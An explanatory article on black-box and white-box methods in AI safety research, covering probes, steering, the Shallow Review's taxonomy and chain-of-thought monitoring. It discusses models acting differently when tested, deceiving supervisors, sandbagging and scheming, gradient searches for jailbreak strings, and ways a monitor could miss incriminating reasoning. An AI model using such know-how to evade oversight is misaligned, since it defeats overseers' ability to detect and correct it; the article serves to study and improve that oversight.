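# Black-box and white-box research in AI safety

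## What "black-box" and "white-box" mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals its makers didn't intend. Much of the work now deals with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and its methods fall into two broad groups. With a black-box method, a researcher uses only the model's inputs and outputs, sending prompts, reading the replies, and drawing conclusions from both. With a white-box method, a researcher reads or changes the model's internals, the numbers that turn the prompt into the reply.

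Black-box and white-box researchers do not talk to each other much. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make models act as people want) as deeply split between "behavioral" and "representational" approaches, and treats "black-box" and "white-box" as other names for the same split. Authors variously use the terms for what a researcher may access, the kind of evidence a conclusion rests on, or the purpose of the work, so one study can easily be black-box in one sense and white-box in another.

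### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A long reply takes thousands of these steps.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a large model has many billions of them. They stay the same whatever the user types. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has the model.

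Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Each token starts as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of the tools described below work on it. Changing one word of the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

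The output probabilities are at the top of the stack. A user who sees them can distinguish a model that gave "yes" a 99% probability from one that gave it 51%, even if both replied "yes". The reply alone shows only which token the program drew.

A gradient is a list of rates of change. Pick a quantity that depends on the model's output, usually the loss, which measures how improbable the model found the right answer. For every weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Training repeats one small correction over and over:

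new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The same calculus can be applied to the input to find which change to a prompt or picture would move the output most in a chosen direction, and attackers use this effectively.

Fine-tuning means training a working model further, by the same rule, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The best-known kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the replies they prefer from several, and training adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely.

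The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, is part of the model's output, even though it looks like thinking. It consists of tokens sampled one at a time, like the rest of the reply, and is distinct from the activations that produced it, which are internals.

Researchers who study a model's internals use a few tools, including probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations. To build a probe, they run the model on labeled examples, save the activations at some layer, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from them. Reis and La Cava mention probing work that found that models represent the locations of cities linearly.

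A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction and try to name the concept it represents. They use this method because a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so they learn little from examining neurons one at a time.

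Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. If the direction represents refusal, for example, adding it should make the model decline more requests, and subtracting it should make the model decline fewer.

Probes only read a model's activations, so a probe may well pick up information that the model carries but never uses. Researchers can check by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the direction the probe found and seeing whether the output changes.

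### Where the two words come from

According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, took the concept of the "black box" from electronic engineers. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, described the problem of an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals. The engineer may apply any voltage he likes to the inputs and watch the outputs, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. This problem sometimes arose in practice, as when someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether it was worth sending back for repair.

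Ashby argued that an experimenter can learn only what is in the record of inputs and outputs, and that this record does not single out one mechanism. He compared a heavy wheel turning in liquid on the end of a spring with an electrical circuit containing a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right values, the wheel's dial and the circuit's meter move identically for any sequence of inputs, so someone who can see only the inputs and outputs cannot tell the two apart.

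Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, defined both terms in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). A black box performs a definite operation, but we need not know the structure that performs it. A white box is one we built to a known plan, to produce a relation between input and output that we chose beforehand. Wiener used white boxes to copy a black box's behaviour without opening it. He fed the same random noise to the black box and a set of white ones, and adjusted the white ones until together they behaved as the black box did. The result was a working copy made of known parts, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different" from the original's. A language model fits neither definition well. Its developers have every number in it, but the relation between input and output came from training rather than from a plan they drew up.

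Software testers took the words in a more practical direction. *The Art of Software Testing*, a textbook, uses a toy program that reads three side lengths and names the kind of triangle. Suppose the code contains a special check that labels a triangle with sides 3842, 3842 and 3842 as scalene, meaning that no two sides are equal. A black-box tester works from the specification alone, and can be sure of catching this only by trying every possible input. A white-box tester reads the code and sees the line. That sounds like a clear win for the white box, but reading code has its own explosion. The book describes a program of 10 to 20 statements with a loop that runs up to 20 times and five ways through the loop on each pass. The number of distinct paths is

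5²⁰ + 5¹⁹ + … + 5 ≈ 10¹⁴

and at one test per second they would take 3.2 million years. Even a tester with the time to spare could miss that the program sorts in descending order when the customer wanted ascending, because nothing in the code records what the customer wanted. The book ends up recommending a mixture.

What exactly is white about white-box testing? In Old Dominion University's *Choosing Tests*, a guide to testing, the line falls at how testers pick their tests: black-box testers do it without consulting the implementation. The glossary entry in NIST's *White Box Testing*, from the American standards agency, has two definitions that do not quite agree. According to one, the tester has substantial knowledge of the internal structure. According to the other, the test examines the internal structure, as opposed to what the program does. Now take a tester who studies the code, picks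 a cunning input and then checks only the output. She has the knowledge, so she is doing white-box testing by the one definition, but all she examined was what the program did. The same ambiguity returns in AI safety, where it causes more trouble. (For the tester with partial knowledge, NIST's *focused testing* entry gives "gray box".)

In research on attacking image classifiers, the terms describe how the attacker finds an attack. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network name the wrong object. A white-box attacker has the network and uses its gradients to find the most damaging change to the pixels. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures, and either searches by trial and error or develops the attack on a different network and hopes it also works on the target. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous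 AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the same classes of attack by the access an auditor would need. Queries are enough for transferred attacks and searches without gradients, while the rest require some access to the model's internals. Both kinds of attacker want a wrong answer, and neither has to care why the network gives it.

In explainable AI, the field that tries to give people reasons for automated decisions, the terms describe whether a person can follow how a model works. A short decision tree is a white box. A large neural network is a standard example of a black box, even if its developers publish every weight, because people can't tell from the weights why it made a decision. An attacker who can download such a network has white-box access to it, but the same network is a black box to someone who has to explain why it refused a loan.

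### Access, evidence and aim

AI safety inherited all of this at once, and its writers slide between at least three meanings.

Access is what an investigator is allowed to do to the model. Black-box access lets her only choose inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets her read and change everything inside the model, which for Casper and colleagues includes weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Anything in between is grey-box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes access to output probabilities as grey-box. Casper and colleagues add that there are many degrees of grey-box access, which matter a good deal when laws and contracts have to specify one. An auditor who has the weights but only chats with the model still has white-box access, because access depends on what she is allowed to do.

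The evidence for a conclusion is behavioural if inputs and outputs are enough to support the conclusion, and internal if the conclusion depends on a measurement of the model's weights, activations or gradients, or on a known change to them. A rough test is whether the transcripts alone would support the conclusion.

Cen and Alur distinguish access from evidence. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides how often she can tolerate a false alarm. These choices determine how much evidence she needs, which in turn determines how much access she should ask for. They also hold that black-box evidence has an advantage because it can be definitively attributed to the system under audit, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, an auditor can be sure that a lender's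 model turned down an applicant, but what a pattern in the model's activations means is open to argument.

The aim of a piece of research is what would count as success. The aim is behavioural if success means predicting or changing what the model does, whatever the internal reason. It is mechanistic if success means finding the process that produces the behaviour, so two models that behave the same but work differently inside would need different answers. For example, one equation is enough to predict the dial on both Ashby's wheel and his circuit, but explaining how they work takes two descriptions.

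The only strict link among the three is that internal evidence requires more than black-box access. Otherwise, they vary more or less independently.

Fine-tuning causes the most confusion. Fine-tuning a model on preferred answers requires computing gradients through the whole network and changing its weights. In terms of access, this is about as white-box as work gets, and Casper and colleagues accordingly list fine-tuning among the things a black-box auditor cannot do. Yet Reis and La Cava define behavioural alignment as work based only on inputs and outputs, and give RLHF as its most popular method. This also makes sense, because the people who rank replies in RLHF judge only outputs, and nobody claims to have learned how the model works. Reis and La Cava also list fine-tuning among the representational methods, for cases where a feature found inside the model guides it. Both kinds of fine-tuning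 change the weights in much the same way, but they are guided by different evidence.

A gradient-based attack on a language model similarly combines white-box and black-box methods. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which are internal, to find a string of text that triggers a harmful reply. Anyone who can chat with the model can then confirm the result by entering the string and reading the reply.

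Experimental psychology has always used the opposite combination, black-box access with a mechanistic aim. Ashby mentioned the psychologist who watches a rat in a maze and tries to infer something about nerves he cannot see. Similarly, a researcher might ask whether a language model adds long numbers by carrying digits or by recalling sums from its training data. Errors should be concentrated in sums with many carries if the model carries, and in sums with numbers that rarely appear in print if it recalls. The researcher can write a few thousand sums that separate the two hypotheses and send them through an ordinary chat window. The result could refute the recall hypothesis, which would be a finding about mechanism, but it cannot prove that the model carries, for the reason Ashby gave.

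A probe can also be useful to someone who doesn't care how the model works internally. A company might run one on every conversation as an alarm and care only about how often it goes off correctly.

| Work | Access it needs | Evidence | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a model on a fixed set of questions | Black-box | Behavioural | Behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | White-box, or grey-box if the developer runs the training for a customer | Behavioural | Behaviour |
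| Searching for a harmful prompt with gradients | White-box | Behavioural | Behaviour |
| Comparing errors on sums with many and few carries | Black-box | Behavioural | Mechanism |
| Running a probe as an alarm | Grey-box or white-box (activations) | Internal | Behaviour |
| Steering along a direction to learn what it does | Grey-box or white-box (activations) | Internal | Mechanism |

### One question, asked in two ways

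Safety researchers worry about whether a model knows it is being tested, because test results would be misleading if the model behaved well only during tests. This question is also useful for illustrating the three senses, because "know" is vague enough that it could be meant in any of them.

The most obvious way to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested is to ask it. An investigator gives the model a task, reads its answer and then asks whether the task was a test. She repeats this over a few hundred tasks, half from benchmarks and half from real users, and counts how often the model is right. Without the real users' tasks, a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. Her access is black-box and her evidence is behavioural. One weakness of this method is that the question itself hints at a test, since ordinary users seldom ask it. Another is that a model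 that answers "no" could have recognised the test but learned to deny it, rather than failed to recognise it.

She can also give the model the same request in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like it comes from a customer, and compare what it does. If it refuses in the exam and complies for the customer, it is responding to the difference, even if it says otherwise. This is still black-box work, but it tests whether the difference affects the model's behavior instead of relying on the model's self-report.

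With access to activations she can build a probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a very simple recipe. The researchers ran a model on text from testing contexts and on text from deployment contexts (deployment means ordinary use after release), and took the average activation vector for each. If *a* is the average for tests and *b* the average for deployment, the probe is the direction from one to the other, scaled to length one:

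*v* = (*a* − *b*) / ‖*a* − *b*‖

They did this for six training datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, for a total of 480 probes, and kept the best probe from each dataset. They also compared the probes with rules that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions that had the same statistics as the trained probe. If a rule based on prompt length had done as well, there would be little reason to think the probes detected awareness.

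*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes two more steps for turning a direction into a yes or no. First, the researchers projected a new prompt's activations at the probe's layer onto *v* and averaged the results into a single score, which is higher when the activations lie further towards the test side. Then they chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the share of tests that the probe flags minus the share of deployment prompts that it flags by mistake. A probe that flags 80 in 100 tests and 30 in 100 deployment prompts has a J of 0.5, and guessing has a J of about zero. They set the threshold on one labelled dataset, so it may work badly on a different mixture of prompts.

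Even with internal evidence, it can be unclear what a probe has detected. Benchmark prompts tend to have stock formats and a neutral tone, while real users are chattier, so a probe that separates the two groups might be detecting format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) partly controlled for format and genre and concluded that such probes are highly sensitive to format, which limits their use as safety tools. It left open whether models are aware of tests at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful design with 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, differing only in the wording that suggests a test or a real user. This removes much of the format problem but may introduce another. Some of the test versions openly mention a benchmark or test, so a direction built from them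 could partly track those mentions, which are much easier to recognize than subtle signs that there is no real user.

Suppose the probe scores high on some prompt, but the model answers no when asked directly. The high score doesn't establish that the model is lying. If the aim is to predict whether the model will act differently after release, neither result settles the question, and the comparison of two wrappings is probably the best evidence. If the aim is to understand the mechanism, the probe has shown that the activations at that layer contain something that separates these prompts. The natural next step is to push the activations towards the deployment side during a test and see whether the model starts responding to the examiner as it would to a customer. If it does, the direction plays some part in producing the behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a distinction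 that is present in the activations but doesn't affect what the model does.

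## How reviews of the field sort research agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the small research consultancy Arb Research, divides the field first into black-box and white-box work. It is the third edition of an annual list of who is working on what in technical AI safety, and the latest as of October 2026. Its reviewers call the list shallow because they are specialists in almost none of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

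The headings changed between 2023 and 2024, but many of the research programmes under them stayed the same. Tracing these programmes from their old headings to their new ones shows which programmes the new headings group together or separate.

### Three editions, three sets of headings

The 2023 edition had four headings. "Understand existing models" covered evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), interpretability, and the science of how networks learn. "Control the thing" covered attempts to prevent deception, edit models, teach them human values and keep their goals stable. "Make AI solve it" covered using AI systems to help people supervise or align other AI systems, and "theory" covered mathematical and philosophical work on agents. The first two headings sort research by its aim. Researchers who test a model's behavior and researchers who read its activations both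 want to understand it, so their work shared a heading, though they might use none of the same tools.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept these four and added two. "Safety by design", on how to avoid deep learning altogether, had one full entry, a plan by the company Conjecture to build AI from "cognitive programs" that partly imitate human reasoning. "Miscellaneous" held work that was hard to classify, mostly from organisations that pursue several lines of research, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Much of the "juiciest" work was in this category, and the review concluded that either its taxonomy was wrong or a tree was the wrong structure for it.

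In 2025 Arb Research made black-box versus white-box the main split in its review, "instead of 'control' vs 'understanding'". The reviewers wanted "to accommodate shifts in the domain", but they don't say which shifts. They also describe the new agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", a claim that is easier to check. In 2024 many entries were for a group of people. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training, appeared under the name of Timaeus, an organisation working on it. In 2025 the entry became "learning dynamics and developmental interpretability", with no organisation in the title. Tools are an obvious alternative to sorting research by who does it, which may explain most of the switch to black-box versus white-box.

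The new headings only partly correspond to the old ones. Arb Research describes "black-box safety" as work to "understand and control current model behaviour", which includes both verbs from the old headings, and explains "white-box safety" as "i.e. Interpretability". Neither explanation has much to do with access to a model's internals. The first black-box entry is iterative alignment, the reviewers' name for RLHF and similar training that nudges a model by optimising its outputs. This training uses only the model's outputs as evidence, but it requires access to the weights in order to change them.

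The split also covers only part of the field. The 2025 edition has five more headings at the same level: safety by construction, "make AI solve it", theory, evaluations, and "multi-agent first" (work on groups of AI systems and on whose values they should follow).

No 2026 edition has appeared. The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so a successor on the same schedule would not be due before the end of 2026, and the reviewers have talked about replacing the annual post with a continuously updated list. They also warn that their taxonomy is specific to its year, so "black-box" and "white-box" may not remain top-level categories for long.

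### How the reviewers sort

The list groups work into about 70 research agendas. A set of papers and people counts as an agenda if they have similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" in common. This definition is loose enough that Arb Research places Anthropic's Circuits work, a tightly organised interpretability programme, at one end of the range and iterative alignment, which it calls "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", at the other.

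The reviewers first collected every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. They added all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, a year of posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong (two websites where much of the field publishes), and whatever they came across on Twitter and at conferences. This produced more than 3,000 links. A language model then removed the irrelevant ones and proposed an agenda for each of the rest. The model missed things systematically, so people went through the filtered list by hand and reclassified it. They divided the agendas among the team, splitting and merging them as they went. Finally, they had ten friends look over the roughly 80-page draft and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew.

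They also tried to have an AI rebuild the taxonomy from the papers upwards, but the results "weren't very good". If safety research divided naturally into black-box and white-box work, a program that groups papers by similarity ought to find something like that division. The failure is only weak evidence that no natural grouping exists, because the reviewers spend just a sentence or two on the attempt and mention better techniques they have yet to try. The attempt does show that the 2025 headings come from the judgement of a few well-read people.

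In 2023 each piece of work went into one cluster. By 2025 the same paper or person could appear in several, which is why Arb Research calls its tree "not a dumb partition". For example, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears under two black-box agendas, character training and emergent misalignment, and one white-box agenda, model diffing. This helps readers find the paper from any of the three, but anyone who adds up the entries will count it three times.

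The totals are rough in other ways too. Arb Research gives the number of links as about 800 in one place and about 700 in another, and the size of the original scrape as either more than 3,000 or more than 2,000. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200. The increase since 2024 overstates the field's growth, which the reviewers put at about 20% a year, and they say they looked harder this time.

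Some of the details were wrong as well. One entry, "neglected approaches", covers a programme at the company AE Studio to test promising ideas that others overlook. Someone from AE Studio commented that the entry's three papers had correct links but titles that looked made up. The one critique listed did not seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers say they wrote the review themselves, used language models for one simple task at a time, and watched the results closely.

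A later copy from Arb Research has different titles in that entry and no critique. However, it attributes a paper on inoculation prompting to Nevan Wichers and colleagues under one agenda and to Said Boulite and colleagues under another, so there are probably more such errors. They are unlikely to move a paper from one side of the split to the other, but they are a good reason not to rely on the list for authorship.

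### What the 2025 list contains

The table below shows how many papers and posts Arb Research lists for each agenda under black-box, white-box and evaluations. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* page has the same figures for evaluations. The totals are sums of listings, so they include some papers more than once.

| Black-box: 222 | White-box: 202 | Evaluations: 183 |
|---|---|---|
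| Control: 22 | Sparse coding (sparse autoencoders and their relatives): 44 | Red-teaming (attacking models to see what they do): 57 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities): 18 | Reverse engineering: 33 | Capabilities: 34 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring: 17 | Other interpretability: 19 | Other evaluations: 20 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning): 17 | Activation engineering (steering): 15 | Autonomy: 13 |
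| Iterative alignment after pretraining: 16 | Learning dynamics: 14 | Deception: 13 |
| Model values and preferences: 14 | Structure of representations: 13 | Situational awareness and self-awareness: 11 |
| Character training: 13 | Data attribution (tracing behaviour to training examples): 12 | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance): 9 |
| Using models to align other models: 12 | Lie and deception detectors: 11 | Scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own goals): 7 |
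| Written rules and constitutions for models: 11 | Monitoring concepts: 11 | Weapons of mass destruction: 6 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning: 11 | Extracting hidden knowledge: 9 | Progress towards human-level AI: 5 |
| Model psychopathology (oddities and glitches): 9 | Model diffing (comparing a model before and after fine-tuning): 9 | Steganography (hidden messages in outputs): 5 |
| Synthetic data: 8 | Human inductive biases (parallels with human learning): 6 | Self-replication: 3 |
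| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model): 6 | Causal abstractions (matching a network to a simpler algorithm): 3 | |
| Guidance in the prompt: 5 | Pragmatic interpretability: 3 | |
| Data quality: 5 | | |
| Assistance games (models of an AI learning what people want): 5 | | |
| Harm reduction for open weights: 5 | | |
| Inoculation prompting (asking for mild misbehaviour in training so that it doesn't spread): 4 | | |
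| Steering at inference time: 4 | | |
| Data filtering: 4 | | |
| Effects of stories about AI on AI: 4 | | |
| Mild optimisation (aiming for "good enough"): 4 | | |
| Defence against poisoned data: 3 | | |
| Neglected approaches: 3 | | |
| Iterative alignment during pretraining: 2 | | |

Black-box and white-box work look about equal in these figures, mostly because evaluations are counted separately. Evaluations are among the most behavioural kinds of research, and the reviewers label the biggest evaluation agendas as behavioural science. They gave evaluations their own heading because there are so many of them. Counting them as black-box work brings the totals to 405 black-box and 202 white-box, a ratio of about two to one, depending on how many evaluations also look inside the model.

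The counts also depend on how much each agenda's researchers publish. Iterative alignment has 18 outputs across its two entries, though the reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on it, mostly inside companies. Sparse coding, whose researchers write many papers, has 44.

The four remaining headings hold another 165 listings: 65 for theory, 62 for multi-agent work, 25 for making AI solve it and 13 for safety by construction. Together, the black-box and white-box headings cover 424 of the 772 listings, or 55%.

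It makes sense to separate theory from the other categories, because a mathematician trying to define what an agent is has no model to prompt or open. But one theory agenda, heuristic explanations, could just as well be classed as white-box. It aims to formalise mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, so that people can predict when an unusual input will cause extreme behaviour. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* sums it up as "mech interp plus formal verification", where "mech interp" is mechanistic interpretability.

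### Five agendas that changed places

**Activation engineering**, also called steering, had two entries in 2023, one under understanding and one under control. In 2024 the reviewers listed it only under control, among the "surgical model edits", though they remarked that it was just as much a kind of interpretability. In 2025 they moved it to the white-box side, next to concept monitoring. This grouping makes sense because a researcher can often use the same direction in a model's activations to detect a concept and to strengthen it. But steering is also an alternative to fine-tuning, which is now under a different heading, and someone who wants a more honest model has to choose between the two or combine them.

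The reviewers moved lie detection in a similar way, but the result was less helpful. In 2024 they grouped together agendas for preventing deception "through methods besides mechanistic interpretability". The group included Cadenza, which was building white-box dishonesty detectors, and a proposal to keep a model's chain of thought honest enough to be useful for monitoring. By 2025 the reviewers had classified lie detectors as white-box and chain-of-thought monitoring as black-box. Both methods are meant to catch a model that deceives its supervisors, but lie detectors use its activations and chain-of-thought monitoring uses its written reasoning. A developer deciding how to monitor a model would want to compare the two, and the older grouping made that easier.

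Evaluations used to share the "understand existing models" heading with interpretability. The reviewers were never sure that evaluations belonged there, and in 2024 called them "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input". Evaluations now have their own heading, which separates them from both interpretability and the black-box agendas. The first separation makes sense if agendas are sorted by the tools they use, but the second is harder to justify.

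Some researchers study strange model behaviour, such as nonsense strings that make a language model act oddly, or the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. The 2024 review listed this work under understanding, as "eliciting model anomalies", and called it "not an agenda, an input". The 2025 review made it a black-box agenda, model psychopathology, and grouped it with emergent misalignment, character training and model values under model psychology. In all of these, researchers study the model rather as a psychologist studies a subject. According to Arb Research, the hope behind the agenda is that strange behaviour will help people build theories of how models think, much as the study of aphasia (the loss of language after brain damage) helped cognitive science. Researchers who want such theories will eventually want to examine the model's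 internals.

Finally, guaranteed-safe AI moved from "control" to safety by construction, which is outside both main headings. Its researchers want AI systems to produce outputs, such as code or a plan for running a machine, with a quantitative guarantee that those outputs meet a formal specification. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the world in which the output will be used. Transcripts and activations would not supply it, so the agenda would not have fit under either of the new headings.

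Much of the old control heading became black-box, including iterative alignment and the agenda called simply control, whose researchers assume that a model may be working against them and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. But the reviewers divided the agendas under each of the old headings, control and understanding, among black-box, white-box and a heading outside both. Their announcement is accurate in saying "instead of", since the new headings are not just new names for the old ones.

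### A second label for the kind of work

Arb Research gives many agendas a second label, adapted from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, for the kind of work they mainly involve. Engineering means iterating over outputs until they improve. Behavioural work tries to understand the relationship between inputs and outputs, and cognitive work tries to understand the algorithms that connect them. Mathematics and philosophy provide concepts for the other approaches. Here is how some of the agendas fall when the labels cross the main split:

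| Label | Black-box agendas | White-box agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Safeguards, chain-of-thought monitoring, written rules, data filtering, synthetic data, inoculation prompting | |
| Engineering and behavioural | Control | |
| Behavioural | Emergent misalignment | Data attribution |
| Behavioural and cognitive | Model psychopathology | |
| Engineering and cognitive | Unlearning, assistance games | Sparse coding, activation engineering |
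| Cognitive | Model values | Reverse engineering, extracting hidden knowledge, lie detectors, causal abstractions, pragmatic interpretability |

Only one black-box agenda is in the behavioural row, while at least ten have the engineering label and no other. "Black-box" is therefore not just another word for "behavioural". Most black-box work aims to make models behave well, and the work that mainly studies behaviour falls under evaluations. The white-box column is closer to what one would expect, since nearly everything in it is at least partly cognitive. To this extent, the old distinction between controlling and understanding still underlies the new one.

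One exception is research on model values, in which researchers test whether a language model has a coherent set of preferences. They can offer the model many pairs of outcomes, record its choices, and look for a utility function that fits them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Researchers can do this through an ordinary chat window, so the work can be entirely black-box in its access and evidence. But they want to learn about the values behind the answers, so the reviewers reasonably call it "cognitivist science".

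Data attribution is the reverse case. The researcher starts with something the model did, such as making a false claim, and tries to find out which training examples were responsible. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer the question but take far too much computation, so many methods instead use gradients to estimate how the output would have changed if a given example had counted for more or less in training. This requires white-box access, but the aim is labelled behavioural because the result links training data to outputs without describing the algorithm in between.

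Other labels are harder to defend. On its *Pragmatic interpretability* page, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety labels the agenda "cognitive", but the researchers pursuing it have given up on complete reverse engineering and use probes and steering to get quick, measurable results on practical problems. That sounds more like engineering by Ngo's definitions, as the reviewers give them. On its *Inference-time* page, the review labels steering as engineering and places it on the black-box side, though the description includes manipulating a model's internal representations.

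The reviewers call these labels their "best guess", and the labels can change from one year to the next. They labelled sparse coding cognitive in 2024 and partly engineering in 2025, although their description of it hardly changed. The researchers may have become more practical, or the reviewers may have changed their minds, but a reader can't tell which from the labels alone.

The second axis of Ngo's scheme is how bad a situation the researchers are preparing for. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and its goals are short-sighted. In the worst case, models seek power, hide messages in their outputs and deceive people without ever having practised. The pessimistic case is somewhere in between. Many entries are labelled "average", which the scheme doesn't define but which presumably means "optimistic". Reverse engineering, the extraction of hidden knowledge and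 causal abstractions all target the worst case, while safeguards, data filtering and chain-of-thought monitoring target the average one. So people who expect a treacherous model are somewhat more likely to want to look inside it. The big exception is control, a black-box agenda built for the worst case. Sparse coding and activation engineering are also exceptions, since they are white-box agendas that target the average case.

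### Dividing the field by problem or by stage

Arb Research also has a third set of labels, which sorts agendas by the problems they address. The problems come from a list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. These labels group agendas that the 2025 headings separate. For example, the reviewers link the problem that a superintelligence can fool human supervisors to chain-of-thought monitoring and synthetic data on the black-box side, to reverse engineering and the extraction of hidden knowledge on the white-box side, and to guaranteed-safe AI, which is on neither side.

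The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also includes a list by Grietzer and Jha, who think people should stop using the word "alignment" because it has too many meanings. They replace it with six problems, including preventing AI agents from taking over, making the information processing of AI systems intelligible to people, and getting the systems to solve problems as specified. Of these three, only intelligibility clearly calls for white-box research. Researchers use both black-box and white-box methods on the other two. Sorting agendas by problem therefore gives little idea of researchers' daily work, but it shows which methods are alternatives for solving the same problem.

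Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan starts by dividing harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people and systems, none of which is individually at fault. To defend against misalignment, the plan relies first on training the model well, and then on monitoring and access restrictions to limit the damage if training fails. Interpretability supports both defences. In a plan like this, white-box research is one of several ways to strengthen a defence, and it would be odd to treat it as half of the field.

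*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the stages of an engineering project instead. It begins with risk assessment, which covers evaluations of systems, their effects on the world, and the risk of losing control of them. The next stage is development, which consists of specifying what the system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Evaluations are prominent in the Shallow Review because there are many of them. They are prominent here for a better reason, which is that people need to assess risk whatever methods they use, and can do so from outside or inside the system. One drawback is that similar tests may appear under both risk assessment and verification.

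Arb Research's reviewers begin their white-box section by admitting that it "isn't very conceptually clean". They refer readers to DeepMind and to a paper on open problems in interpretability for "strong frames which are not useful for descriptive purposes". They similarly describe model psychology as a set of things people happen to be doing.

This defence has a lot of merit. Someone who sorts research by its role in a plan for making AI safe tends to overlook research that has no role in the plan. It isn't obvious where DeepMind's scheme would put work that collects strange glitches in language models, or that studies whether stories about evil AI make AI worse. The Shallow Review has a place for both. Its stated purpose is to let people look up what is happening and find out whom to ask. For that, headings need to be easy to guess, and it is fine to list the same paper three times. Black-box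 and white-box work fairly well as headings, since most people who know what a sparse autoencoder is will guess correctly which one it is under.

The defence fails when people use the headings to measure something. A funder who wants to know whether white-box research is neglected will get different answers from 222 against 202 and 405 against 202, though the two comparisons differ only in where an editor put the evaluations. The headings are also a poor guide for a developer who wants to know every available way to detect when a model is lying. Searching for Dalrymple's problem about fooling human supervisors would work better, because it leads both to researchers who read the chain of thought and to those who read the activations.

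## Agendas that fit neither side

Six agendas are hard to place in any scheme based on the distinction between black-box and white-box research, either because the researcher needs one kind of access but collects another kind of evidence, or because the agenda includes methods of both kinds.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the reasoning the first model writes before acting and flags anything that looks like an intention to misbehave. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to review it. Arb Research classifies this as black-box work because the monitor supervises written reasoning "rather than studying the actual internal states".

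Researchers who recommend monitoring a model's chain of thought distinguish it from ordinary output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding the final answer. If nobody grades the reasoning, training shapes it only through its effect on the answer, and so treats it "largely the same as activations". A model could then lose reward for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, but not for admitting it in its reasoning.

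The reasoning appears in the text partly because of the architecture of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only upwards through its layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Models also tend to think out loud on problems they could solve silently, but a developer has less reason to rely on this propensity, since a change in training could remove it.

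Korbak and colleagues list gaps in their own argument. The argument establishes only that some of the reasoning must be in the text, and the incriminating part might be short enough to stay in the activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The text could also drift away from readable English, since a reward for correct answers doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reached them.

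Whether chain-of-thought monitoring counts as black-box also depends on which text the monitor reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's activations, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation for users. A summary may leave out hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. When a company shows customers only summaries, the raw chain is an output of the model but not of the product, so an outside auditor with a customer's account can't do the "black-box" monitoring that the company does.

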